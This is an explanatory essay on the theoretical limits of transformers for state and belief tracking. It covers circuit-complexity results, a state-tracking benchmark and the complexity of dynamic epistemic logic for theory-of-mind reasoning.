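In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. The limit concerns the task of applying several functions in a row, when the prompt gives each function as a table. For example, one table might list every student's tutor, a second every tutor's office and a third each office's building. Finding the building where a particular student's tutor has an office means composing the three functions.

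A text-generating transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions unless its width is at least some power of the input length. That power is fixed for a given L and gets smaller as L grows. Adding either one more layer or a chain of thought makes the task exponentially easier. With the extra layer, a much narrower model can solve it.

The proof relies on the fact that when a text-generating model processes an early table, it has no access to what comes later. The paper shows that a model that can look in both directions needs exponentially fewer layers for the same kind of task. A similar lower bound for two-way models would be much harder to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that it would be a technical breakthrough because it would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits made of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1.

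Chen, Peng and Wu prove, without any assumption, that the exact number of layers matters when a question requires following several links in a row. Their result does not settle the five-cup problem, because it concerns a fixed number of functions whose tables grow with the input. In the cups game, the number of events grows and every event is a table with five entries. Their result also does not separate TC0 from NC1, since a constant-depth circuit can perform a fixed number of lookups.

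### The state of the conjecture in December 2026

Whether TC0 differs from NC1 was still an open question on December 5, 2026. According to Merrill and colleagues, nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. The claim about five cups therefore depends on a conjecture, as does any claim that a problem in P is too hard for fixed-depth transformers because it lies outside TC0.

AI systems settled several major questions about computation in autumn 2026. One result is a lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits that decide whether a list of binary words contains any repetition. OpenAI's November proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 included a lower bound for this problem on a kind of network related to circuits. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) explains that circuits with two-input gates therefore need at least about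 N(log N)^η gates for a list of N bits, where η is some positive constant. This is the first such bound for a problem in P that grows faster than every multiple of N, and the best earlier one was about 4N. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the step from networks to circuits, but no explicit value for η is known.

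This result is still a long way from separating TC0 and NC1. A separation requires showing that constant-depth threshold circuits for some problem in NC1 need more than polynomial size, and N(log N)^η is smaller than N². Even a stronger lower bound for checking a list for repetitions couldn't separate the two classes, because a constant-depth circuit can compare all pairs of words at once, which puts the problem in AC0 and therefore in TC0.

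The known lower bounds for threshold circuits are also weak. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, describes the record lower bound on the number of wires, the connections between gates. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. This is about n^1.07 at depth 3 and n^1.01 at depth 5. The new bound also applies to threshold circuits, because the number of two-input gates needed to count bits is proportional to the number of bits, but it is weaker than the 1997 bound at any fixed depth.

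A seemingly small improvement in the known lower bounds could settle whether TC0 differs from NC1. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed that the two classes differ if there is a fixed ε greater than 0 such that evaluating Boolean formulas, an NC1-complete problem, requires n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell later showed that a bound like the one for parity would also be enough if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every c greater than 1. Proving such a bound would require getting around the natural-proofs barrier, which nobody has managed.

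Other lower bounds from 2026 apply to weaker circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) builds on another OpenAI result to strengthen the bounds for AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) covers threshold gates, but only in circuits of depth two. Even at that depth, the bound is just under n³ wires and applies to a problem from a class believed to be far larger than P.

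The main evidence for the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is that decades of work have produced no constant-depth circuit for an NC1-complete problem. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that trained transformers could provide a further test. If one learned such a problem and still solved it perfectly on harder examples, that would hint that the classes are equal. Transformers' failures on A₅ are only weak evidence for the conjecture, because transformers also fail to learn some problems in TC0. If the classes are equal, a transformer might be able to use a TC0 circuit for an NC1-complete problem, since Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed transformers that can evaluate any TC0 circuit given in their input.

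Another widely used conjecture, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), did turn out to be false. It concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Under SETH, the time needed for large k comes arbitrarily close to that of trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves k-SAT for every fixed k in roughly 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes both SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis.

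Some well-known results about attention assumed SETH. Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Mahesakya Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde used it in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) to argue that computing attention takes time quadratic in the input length. Josh Alman and Zhao Song's *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) gives an algorithm that approximates attention in nearly linear time when the numbers in the queries, keys and values are small enough. That algorithm does not depend on SETH, but the paper also used SETH to show that no algorithm can do much better than quadratic time when the numbers are somewhat larger. The refutation of SETH removes the support for these lower bounds, but does not itself provide a faster way to compute attention. The bounds concern how long a forward pass takes to run, not which problems it can solve, and neither the TC0 theorem nor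 Barrington's theorem assumes SETH.

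## Which belief-tracking problems need more layers

One can argue that a transformer cannot follow many people's beliefs. Tracking a belief is a kind of state tracking, which takes more layers as the story gets longer, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Each extra person adds another state to track, so on this argument a large cast should exhaust the layers even sooner. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) comes close to this conclusion. It describes language models that make errors on inferences of only two steps, and calls it unsurprising that models do worse on long conversations among several agents.

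Only the premise about the forward pass holds without qualification. Stories certainly involve state tracking, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists following the entities in a narrative as a practical use of state tracking. But whether state tracking needs more layers depends on the events, as the difference between four cups and five shows. The circuit theorems concern the state of a world, not people's beliefs about it, so they do not directly establish whether beliefs are harder to track or whether extra people require more layers. The derivations below answer both questions for the event-and-observer model. They do not come from a published paper, but each takes only a few lines to check.

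### Overwriting events

When the story gives the marble's new location at every move, where Sally thinks it is depends only on the last move she saw. Finding that move takes two steps, because stories rarely specify who watched each move. The reader has to work out which moves Sally saw from who came in and who left, and then find the last one.

A transformer can do this with two rounds of attention. In the first round, at each sentence where someone leaves, one attention head finds the marble's most recent move and another finds that person's most recent entrance, counting the start of the story as an entrance for anyone already there. If the move came after the entrance, the person saw it, and the feed-forward step stores the marble's new place at the position of the leaving sentence. Otherwise it stores nothing. In the second round, at the question "Where does Sally think the marble is?",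 a head finds Sally's latest departure with a stored place and retrieves that place. If Sally has come back, the model also makes the first comparison at the question, in case she has seen a move since her return. In the marble story she has seen no move since then, so the answer is still the basket.

The number of rounds does not depend on the length of the story or the number of characters. Each departure concerns one person, so no position has to hold a list of everyone present. A story with several rooms needs slightly more computation to match the room where the move happens with the observer's room, but the number of layers is still fixed.

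Sally thinks the marble is in the basket exactly when she saw some event put it there and saw no later move. AND, OR and NOT gates can check this for every event at once, so the problem is in AC0 and does not require threshold gates.

The lookups do require enough precision to tell the latest event from the one before it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one layer can retrieve the last write to a variable if numbers have O(log n) bits and attention puts all its weight on the best match. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over every token. According to the paper, when most of the model uses a fixed number of bits per number, ordinary attention works at every input length for only some overwriting problems.

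Trained models seem to rely on lookup. Mozer and colleagues attribute much of the transformer's success to its ability to turn state tracking into retrieval from the text. Tang and colleagues found that language models gather the relevant operations at the last token instead of updating a world state as they process the text.

### Permuting events

Now suppose every event rearranges five cups. For an agent a, we replace each event that a missed with "do nothing":

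gₜ = fₜ if a is in Oₜ, and gₜ = "do nothing" otherwise

The agent's belief is then gₙ(… g₂(g₁(s₀)) …). Doing nothing is an element of S₅, so computing this belief is an S₅ word problem with one element for each event in the story. In the earlier example, Cal's sequence becomes "swap 1 and 2", "do nothing", "do nothing", "swap 1 and 4".

Tracking a belief is thus no harder than tracking the world, apart from the fixed number of layers needed to work out who saw what. It can also be just as hard, even with only one agent. If Ann sees every swap, she always knows where the ball is, so a model that could always report her belief could always report the ball's position. Unless TC0 = NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough to do that for swap sequences of every length.

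Tracking the belief of an agent who missed some events can take fewer layers than tracking the truth. Suppose Cal saw 8 swaps out of 1,000. Once lookups have linked each swap he saw to the previous one he saw, the doubling method composes all 8 in three rounds, whereas finding the ball's true position takes ten. Seeing the ball under a cup reduces the depth further, because only the swaps Cal has watched since then matter. The depth needed to track his belief grows with the logarithm of the number of those swaps, not the logarithm of the story's length.

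A fixed number of layers is enough to track three or four cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that uses eight layers for each stage of counting modulo a prime number. In this construction, three cups take two stages, or 16 layers, and four cups take four stages, or 32 layers.

### More agents at the same depth

Nothing in Cal's sequence refers to what Ann or Bob thinks, so we can build a separate circuit for each agent and run them in parallel. If the circuit for one agent has s(n) gates and depth d, the circuits for m agents have m·s(n) gates in total and still have depth d. A story of n tokens can name at most n people, so the total is at most n·s(n) gates, which is polynomial whenever s(n) is. Tracking all the agents' beliefs is therefore in TC0 if tracking one agent's is, and takes depth of order log n if tracking one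 agent's does.

Questions about the whole group of agents require very little extra circuitry. To decide whether most agents think the ball is under cup 3, a circuit needs one more threshold gate, which takes one bit from each agent's circuit.

To track agents in parallel, a transformer gives each one its own attention heads and its own part of each vector, so extra agents require more width and memory. Mozer and colleagues similarly write that a model tracking two entities that change location can update each one independently. Experiments suggest that training can produce such a division. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers to predict data generated by interacting agents and found that they tracked each agent in a separate subspace, meaning a separate set of directions in the model's vectors. These subspaces hold the model's posterior about each agent's hidden state, not the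 agent's own belief about the world, but the same layout would suit both.

In the event-and-observer model, therefore, tracking more people does not take more layers. The kind of event determines whether more are needed. Yi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Huang and others (2024) to measure the difficulty of theory-of-mind questions by the number of states an observer has to track. That number leaves out the kind of event, which matters most for depth. A transformer needs no more layers to track a thousand people watching a marble move between named boxes than to track one, but it does need more to track one person watching a thousand swaps of five cups.

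### When people tell each other what they think

Side-by-side circuits work only if no agent's record depends on another's, and in real stories this condition fails because people talk to each other. If Ann tells Bob where she thinks the ball is and he believes her, his record becomes a copy of hers. The event-and-observer model can't represent this because its events change only the world.

Two people can swap beliefs by copying if a third acts as a go-between. Suppose Dan asks Bob where the ball is, then Bob asks Cal, and then Cal asks Dan. If everyone believes what they hear, Bob and Cal have swapped beliefs. Five people with a go-between can rearrange their five beliefs in any way, so finding out what Bob thinks after a long series of such conversations is again the five-cup problem, even if the ball never moves.

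Here the number of people matters only up to six. With five people, the first conversation that changes anyone's mind erases one of the five beliefs, leaving at most four different ones to rearrange, and the problem is then solvable at fixed depth. Beyond six people, the depth needed still grows only with the logarithm of the story's length. Each conversation points back to the event that gave the speaker the belief, so finding the source of Bob's belief means following a single chain of links, which doubling can trace in about log n rounds.

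### Short stories and deep models

These results describe what happens as stories grow without limit, but real stories are short. In a discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), one commenter says that asymptotic results are hard to match with real implementations, and that even networks considered shallow have hundreds of layers. The commenter is right about what a large model could compute, since L rounds of doubling can compose 2ᴸ events, so a shell game with 16 swaps takes only four rounds.

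Depth still matters, because a transformer must use some of its layers to interpret the sentences and work out who was present before it can compose the events. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Erwan Fagnou and others that an entity-tracking task with n state changes requires log n + 1 layers, or 11 for 1,024 changes, and experiments that agree with it.

Hard sequences may also be rare in ordinary text. They probably are in stories about people, because most sentences name the thing that moves and where it goes, and characters often look at the thing again. Code is different. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measured the sensitivity of short Python programs, which is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Many programs had very low sensitivity, but many others had very high sensitivity, which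 is typical of tasks where a reader can't skip to the last relevant step. Conversations in which people pass on rumours might resemble the high-sensitivity programs more than Sally-Anne stories do.

Training also has to find such a solution, and Mozer and colleagues point out that the proof for log n layers does not guarantee this. Training can find something similar when the task is narrow. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to compose permutations and found that the models consistently learned one of two mechanisms, one of which closely resembles the doubling method. The evidence for broader claims is thinner. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) note that most demonstrations of poor state tracking come from tests outside the training distribution, such as sequences longer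 than any the model has seen.

### A benchmark graded by algebraic difficulty

If the theory explains how models behave in practice, models should do well on problems that a fixed number of layers can solve and badly on the rest. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, tests this prediction with StateBench, a set of problems in four tiers.

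| Tier | In code | In a story | Is a fixed number of layers enough? | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | let x = 4 | Ben puts the ball in the box for good | yes | 0.08 |
| Aperiodic | var x = 4 | Ben moves the ball to the box | yes | 0.08 |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | Ben moves the ball five places round a circle | yes | 0.76 |
| General finite | x = y | Ben takes the ball to wherever the hat is | no, unless TC0 = NC1 | 0.75 |

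The results about layers hold for transformers that have O(log n) precision and attend only to the best-matching tokens. The paper proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, these transformers can handle exactly the problems classed as solvable ("soluble").

Every problem starts as a general-finite sequence that mixes swaps of two variables with assignments of new values. The benchmark's designers made three easier versions by replacing the copying steps with increments, plain values or the variable's starting value. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables, and their assignments are in the same positions. Problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and about 64,000 assignments, and each comes in six wordings. In one wording, people move between rooms, with lines such as "Taylor moves to Bob's current location."

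In theory, the problems in the top tier are not all equally hard. With 2 or 4 variables, the swaps generate only solvable groups, so only the general-finite problems with 8 or 16 variables contain the five-cup problem.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 275-million-parameter models from scratch on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems at the training lengths but did not generalize reliably to longer ones. Those with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode each token's position, performed well up to roughly ten times the training length, while those without position embeddings got worse as soon as sequences exceeded it. Neither version fully learned the general-finite problems, even at the training lengths. Eight rounds of doubling would cover 256 assignments, so this failure may be due to training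 as much as depth.

They also trained models built from Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that updates a running summary at every token. These models generalized perfectly on the first three tiers. On general-finite problems they were perfect at the training lengths, and the more expressive of two versions stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths. The ranking of the two architectures agrees with the theory, but the transformers' trouble with longer r-trivial problems does not come from a limit on what they can express.

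Models trained on ordinary text did worse. The open 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 and a recurrent hybrid of the same size reached only about 90% on aperiodic problems. On general-finite problems, every model scored at chance at every length. Chance is 20% because each question offers five possible final states. These are the best scores from any of the six wordings. Small models scored almost perfectly on r-trivial problems in one wording but close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions.

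The researchers also tested four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write out the final state instead of choosing among five. They did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but their accuracy on both soluble and general-finite problems fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper describes them as reasoning models. Any text they wrote before answering would put them outside the TC0 theorem, so their failures are weak evidence about what a single forward pass can do.

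Practical difficulty therefore only partly matches the theory. The harder tiers are harder in practice, but the September models' performance drops sharply between aperiodic and soluble problems, while the theoretical boundary lies between soluble and general-finite ones. The last column of the table shows that sensitivity matches the observed drop much better. Among general-finite problems, the trained models also did worse on those with higher sensitivity. This suggests that a model tracking beliefs may have trouble with any long run of events that each depend on the last, including a shuffle of three cups that a fixed number of layers could in theory follow.

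### The case that the limit matters in practice

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu argue that depth limits models well before a story gets long. If a model updates a state one event at a time, so that sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) for each new input xₜ, every new state has to appear in a higher layer than the one before, until no layers are left. Doubling makes the state move up through the layers much more slowly, but the shallow layers that process later words still can't use a result that first appears in a deep layer.

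The main example from Mozer and colleagues is a story about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the bank to be a river bank. Asked next whether Fred would find an ATM there, it answered that this was highly likely, without acknowledging the change of meaning. Mozer and colleagues explain this with experiments by Michael Lepori and others on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. Its shallow layers represented "bank" as a mixture of both meanings, and only its deeper layers settled on the river. The right meaning was therefore not yet available when the model processed later words in its shallow layers. Mozer and colleagues add that newer and more powerful models make this mistake much less often.

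The same thing could happen in a false-belief story. The lookup for overwriting events has two steps, and the second can't start until the first is finished. If training leads a model to work out who was in the room only in its deep layers, it may have too few layers left to find the last move that person saw. The model could fail a Sally-Anne story for lack of depth, even though the problem is in AC0. This argument is stronger for ordinary stories than the five-cup theorem because it doesn't depend on long sequences or unusual events.

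Another of their examples is weaker evidence about depth. They asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and 41, then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. But the range of possible numbers depends only on the largest guess that got "higher" and the smallest that got "lower", and a constant-depth circuit can find both. In a second game, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 and wrote it down in its reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, so it failed to use a number that was already in its input.

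The article's remark about multi-agent conversations is consistent with the result that a transformer can track agents in parallel. A long conversation has many turns as well as many speakers, and the speakers often tell each other what they think, which makes the records of their beliefs depend on each other. The article reports no experiment that varies the number of agents while keeping the events the same, so it gives no reason to think that more agents alone require more layers.

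As a remedy, Mozer and colleagues favour recurrence, in which information from earlier steps flows forward inside the model without being written out as text. *Olmo Hybrid* is the closest thing to a controlled test at scale. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the rest of the model and its training largely the same. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method for extending their context. Merrill and colleagues say it is not obvious why being able to solve specific formal problems should help on unrelated tasks such as MMLU, and they offer a theoretical explanation. Neither MMLU nor RULER tests belief tracking, so the gains do not show whether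 recurrence improves it.

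## Beliefs about beliefs

In the event-and-observer model, extra names do not make a nested belief harder to compute, even though a sentence such as "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Cal thinks the ball is under cup 2" is hard to follow. A nested belief depends only on the events that everyone in the chain saw, so another name never adds events to consider. In the five-cup story, Ann saw four swaps, Bob saw two of those, and Cal saw one of those two. A circuit needs one AND gate per event to find the events that everyone saw, with an input for each name in the chain, so a chain of thirty names takes no more depth than a chain of two. The rest of the computation is the same as for a first-order belief.

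When people are wrong about who is watching, as with the one-way mirror, the order of the names matters, so a single AND gate is not enough. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by rewriting the story once per name. It works out the story as Ann saw it, then uses that version to work out what Bob saw, and so on down the chain. With GPT-5.4, this method answered every question correctly on a test with chains of up to four names. If the events overwrite, each rewriting is a lookup like the one for Sally's belief, so the depth grows with the number of names in the question but not with the length of the story.

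### Counting the records

A chain of names can be any length, since Ann can think that Bob thinks that Ann thinks something. Ten people form 10 × 9³ = 7,290 chains of four names, even if no name appears twice in a row. But in the event-and-observer model, 2ᵐ − 1 records are enough for m people, which is 1,023 for ten. Answering first- and second-order questions takes only 55 of these records, and answering questions up to fourth order takes 385.

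For 30 people, the full count is over a billion records. A model does not have to store them all, because it can store who saw each event and compute a record only when a question requires it. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (Huang, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats a nested belief as one more object to track, like the position of an apple.

### Possible worlds and event models

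These counts hold only if everyone knows how the story started, what happened in each event they saw, and who else was watching. Dynamic epistemic logic drops all three assumptions. It represents a situation by an epistemic model, which has three parts:

- a set W of possible worlds, each of which is one way things could be;
- an accessibility relation Rₐ for each agent a, where w Rₐ v means that in world w, agent a considers world v possible;
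- a list of the facts that are true in each world.

We can picture the relations as arrows between worlds, labelled with the agents' names. Ann believes something if it is true in every world that her arrows lead to. She believes that Bob believes it if it is true in every world we can reach by following one of her arrows and then one of Bob's.

Unlike a list of places, this notation distinguishes Ann being unsure what Bob believes from Ann believing that Bob is undecided. If Ann is unsure whether Bob saw the ball move from cup 3 to cup 4, she has arrows to two worlds. In one, Bob's only arrow leads to a world with the ball under cup 3, and in the other it leads to a world with the ball under cup 4. If she thinks Bob is undecided, she has an arrow to one world, from which Bob has arrows to both a world with the ball under cup 3 and a world with it under cup 4.

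An event model describes an event in the same way. It has a set E of possible events and a relation Qₐ for each agent, where e Qₐ f means that when e happens, a considers it possible that f is happening instead. Each event e also has a precondition pre(e), which must be true for e to happen, and a postcondition, which lists the facts it changes. The product update combines the two models:

W′ = {(w, e) : pre(e) is true in w}

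(w, e) R′ₐ (v, f) exactly when w Rₐ v and e Qₐ f

Each new world pairs an old world with an event that could have happened there. In one such pair, an agent considers another pair possible if the agent could mistake the first world for the second and the first event for the second.

The number of worlds can therefore multiply at each ambiguous event. In an example from *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018), Ayla flips a coin and hides the result from Blair, who sees that Ayla knows it. The event model has two events, heads and tails, so one world becomes two. If Ayla flips 20 different coins and hides each result, there are 2²⁰ worlds, or about a million.

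This growth begins when an agent has to consider several possibilities. It never happens in the event-and-observer model, where everyone who misses an event is sure that nothing happened, so each agent has exactly one arrow from each world. With ten people, chains of names can lead to at most 1,023 worlds besides the real one, which are the records counted above.

### A message at Waterloo

*On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) illustrates a private message with the battle of Waterloo. Wellington has sent a messenger to tell Blücher that he wants to attack at dawn. When Blücher receives the message, Wellington does not know that it has arrived.

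Before the message arrives, there are two worlds, one where Wellington wants to attack and one where he does not, and only Wellington can tell them apart. In the event model, the event "the message arrives" has the precondition that Wellington wants to attack, and the only other event, "nothing happens", has no precondition. Blücher can tell these events apart, but Wellington believes in either case that nothing is happening. The product update gives four world-event pairs, but one is ruled out because the message cannot arrive in a world where Wellington does not want to attack. Three worlds remain, and A is the real one.

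| World | Does Wellington want to attack? | Has the message arrived? | Wellington considers possible | Blücher considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | B | A |
| B | yes | no | B | B, C |
| C | no | no | C | B, C |

In A, Blücher considers only A possible, so he knows about the attack. Wellington's arrow from A leads to B, where Blücher cannot rule out C, so Wellington thinks that Blücher does not know about the attack. Blücher knows that Wellington thinks this, because Blücher's arrow from A leads back to A, and Wellington's arrow from there leads to B.

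A more realistic Wellington would be unsure whether the messenger had got through. Modelling this uncertainty takes the same three worlds, with extra arrows for Wellington between A and B. Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, work through this version, in which two generals keep sending each other confirmations. After one delivery, the second general knows about the attack. After two, the first knows that the second knows, and each further delivery adds another order of knowledge. The generals never reach common knowledge, which would require every order. Each delivery adds only one world, so the model has n + 2 worlds after n deliveries. A hundred deliveries create hundredth-order knowledge with only 102 worlds, so high orders alone do not make a model large.

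### The muddy children

The muddy-children puzzle also depends on high orders of belief. Ann, Bob and Cal all have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one is muddy. He then asks several times whether they know if they are muddy, and each time they answer honestly and simultaneously. Each child is either muddy or clean, so there are eight possible worlds at the start.

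| Step | What everyone hears | Worlds that drop out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father speaks | At least one child is muddy | the one with no muddy child | 7 |
| Round 1 | Nobody knows | the three with one muddy child | 4 |
| Round 2 | Nobody knows | the three with two muddy children | 1 |
| Round 3 | All three know they are muddy | none | 1 |

If only Ann were muddy, she would see two clean faces and know in round 1 that she was muddy. Nobody knows in round 1, so the children can rule out the worlds with one muddy child. If only Ann and Bob were muddy, Ann would see mud only on Bob. She would know after round 1 that he wasn't the only muddy child, so in round 2 she would know that she was muddy too. Nobody knows in round 2 either, which leaves only the world where all three are muddy.

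The father's statement gives the children new information, even though each of them can already see two muddy faces. Ann considers it possible that she is clean. If she were, Bob would consider it possible that he was clean too. In the world Bob would then be imagining, Cal would see no mud and might think that nobody was muddy. The father's statement rules out this third-order possibility, and without the statement the children would never find out whether they are muddy.

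Although the puzzle involves third-order reasoning, each step only removes worlds. Each step is a public announcement, which is an event model with a single event that everyone observes. Aucher and Schwarzentruber report that with public announcements alone, checking whether a statement is true afterwards takes time polynomial in the size of the starting model, even if the statement concerns common belief. For m children, that model has 2ᵐ worlds. In this puzzle, counting avoids the need to compute over all those worlds. A child who sees k muddy faces, and has heard nobody answer "yes" by the end of round k, must be muddy. Threshold gates can do this counting at a fixed depth.

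### Why the general problem is hard

*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) proves that the general problem, called dynamic belief update, is PSPACE-complete. The input is an epistemic model, a sequence of event models and a statement about what someone believes. The task is to decide whether the statement is true after all the updates.

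The proof turns formulas with "for all" and "there is" into questions about beliefs. An agent believes something if it is true in all worlds accessible to that agent, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one of them. For m variables, the proof uses m agents, one per variable, and m updates, which create a group of worlds for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of values. Agent 1's arrows lead between groups that differ only in x₁, and agent 2's between groups that differ only in x₂. The formula "there is a value of x₁ such that, for all values of x₂, x₁ or x₂ is true" then becomes "agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 believes that x₁ or x₂ is true." Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so belief updating is at least as hard.

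The translation uses only logarithmic memory, so no forward pass within TC0 can solve the problem for inputs of every length, even if TC0 = NC1. A polynomial-length chain of thought cannot solve it either unless P = PSPACE.

Limiting the order of belief does not make the problem tractable, even though the order grows with the number of variables in this proof. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the problem is NP-hard even for first-order questions. This holds even with a single agent. Ambiguous events first create a world for every combination of m yes-or-no facts. Later events mark the worlds that meet a list of conditions, and the question is whether the agent considers a marked world possible. Answering it means deciding whether any combination meets all the conditions,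 which is an NP-complete problem.

### Which restrictions help

To find the source of the difficulty, van de Pol and colleagues asked which of seven quantities must stay small for the remaining running time to be polynomial: the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the size of the preconditions, the number of events in each event model, the number of updates, the length of the final statement and its order. Keeping both the number of events per model and the number of updates small is enough. With at most e events per model and u updates, the running time is eᵘ times a polynomial, because the final model has at most eᵘ times as many worlds as the first. With four events per model, this factor is about a thousand after five updates and about a million after ten.

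Bolander and Lequen settled the last 14 of the 128 combinations of the seven quantities. They found one other minimal set of quantities that makes the problem tractable when they are all small: the number of agents, the number of facts, the size of the preconditions, the length of the statement and the number of updates. Both minimal sets include the number of updates. Under standard conjectures, the problem is intractable when that number is unlimited, even if the other six quantities are small, so a long series of ambiguous events is the main source of difficulty.

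Other restrictions limit the kind of event. The table combines results that Aucher and Schwarzentruber report with those that de Haan and van de Pol proved. "No hidden starting point" means each model marks one world or event as the real one, instead of several candidates.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No events, only a question about a given model | in P |
| Public announcements only | in P |
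| One agent, no hidden starting point, events that change no facts | in P |
| The same, but events can change facts | at least as hard as NP |
| One agent, with several candidates for the real world or event | PSPACE-complete |
| Two agents, three basic facts, semi-private announcements only | PSPACE-hard |

The last row needs the fewest resources. In a semi-private announcement, some agents learn which of two statements is true, while the others learn only that those agents now know. Ayla's hidden coin flip and someone reading a letter in front of a friend are both examples. Everyone knows who is watching and is uncertain only about what the others learned. That uncertainty is enough to make the problem hard, provided that the statements can be about knowledge. Two agents are enough for this, and the problem stays within PSPACE for any number of agents.

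Aucher and Schwarzentruber's algorithm needs only polynomial memory, so memory is not the obstacle. It stores one starting world and one possible event for each update, checks that combination, and then reuses the memory for the next, without ever building the final model. However, the number of combinations can be exponential.

### The objection that people manage

People reason about each other's beliefs every day, so a theory on which this is intractable may overstate its difficulty. Van de Pol and colleagues assume that human abilities must be computable with limited resources, and suggest that an intractable model may be too general, covering cases that people never solve as well as those they do.

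The objection is right about typical cases. PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest inputs, and ordinary false-belief stories are not among them. When Thomas Bolander wrote such stories in dynamic epistemic logic, he needed few updates and at most four events in each. Van de Pol and colleagues caution that these numbers may be small because the experiments are simple, and that it is an open empirical question whether they stay small in real life.

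People also seem to have a limit on the order of beliefs they can track. Van de Pol and colleagues cite several studies that found a marked drop in performance from the fourth order onward, and one with a conflicting result. Limited working memory, rather than computational complexity, could explain the drop. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) builds such a limit into the logic itself. In one example, a listener cannot understand a lie because of her own limit.

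Limiting the order of beliefs helps if the number of agents and basic facts is also fixed and each event's precondition mentions only facts, not beliefs. Everyone's beliefs up to order k after an event then depend only on the event and on their beliefs up to order k before it. There are finitely many combinations of these beliefs, so the problem becomes state tracking in a finite world, and about log n layers are enough. Higher orders can still require a great deal of memory, even when they add little depth, because the number of combinations grows extremely fast. With two agents and one yes-or-no fact, there are at most 2 distinguishable worlds at order zero, 32 at order one and 2⁶⁵ at order two.

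Common knowledge is another shortcut. If everyone at a table watches a card being turned over, one shared record of the card covers every chain of the form "Ann believes that Bob believes", however long. Only events that someone did not see need separate records. A language model could use the same shortcut, but it might treat an event as shared when one person was looking away.

### When beliefs are probabilities

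Dynamic epistemic logic records which worlds an agent considers possible, but not how likely the agent thinks they are. Modelling a negotiator who thinks the other side is probably bluffing requires probabilities. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP for this in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the full state of the world, keeps probabilities over the possible states, and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. In the interactive version, the agent also keeps probabilities over models of the other agents. Each model includes that agent's beliefs, which may be about models of the first agent.

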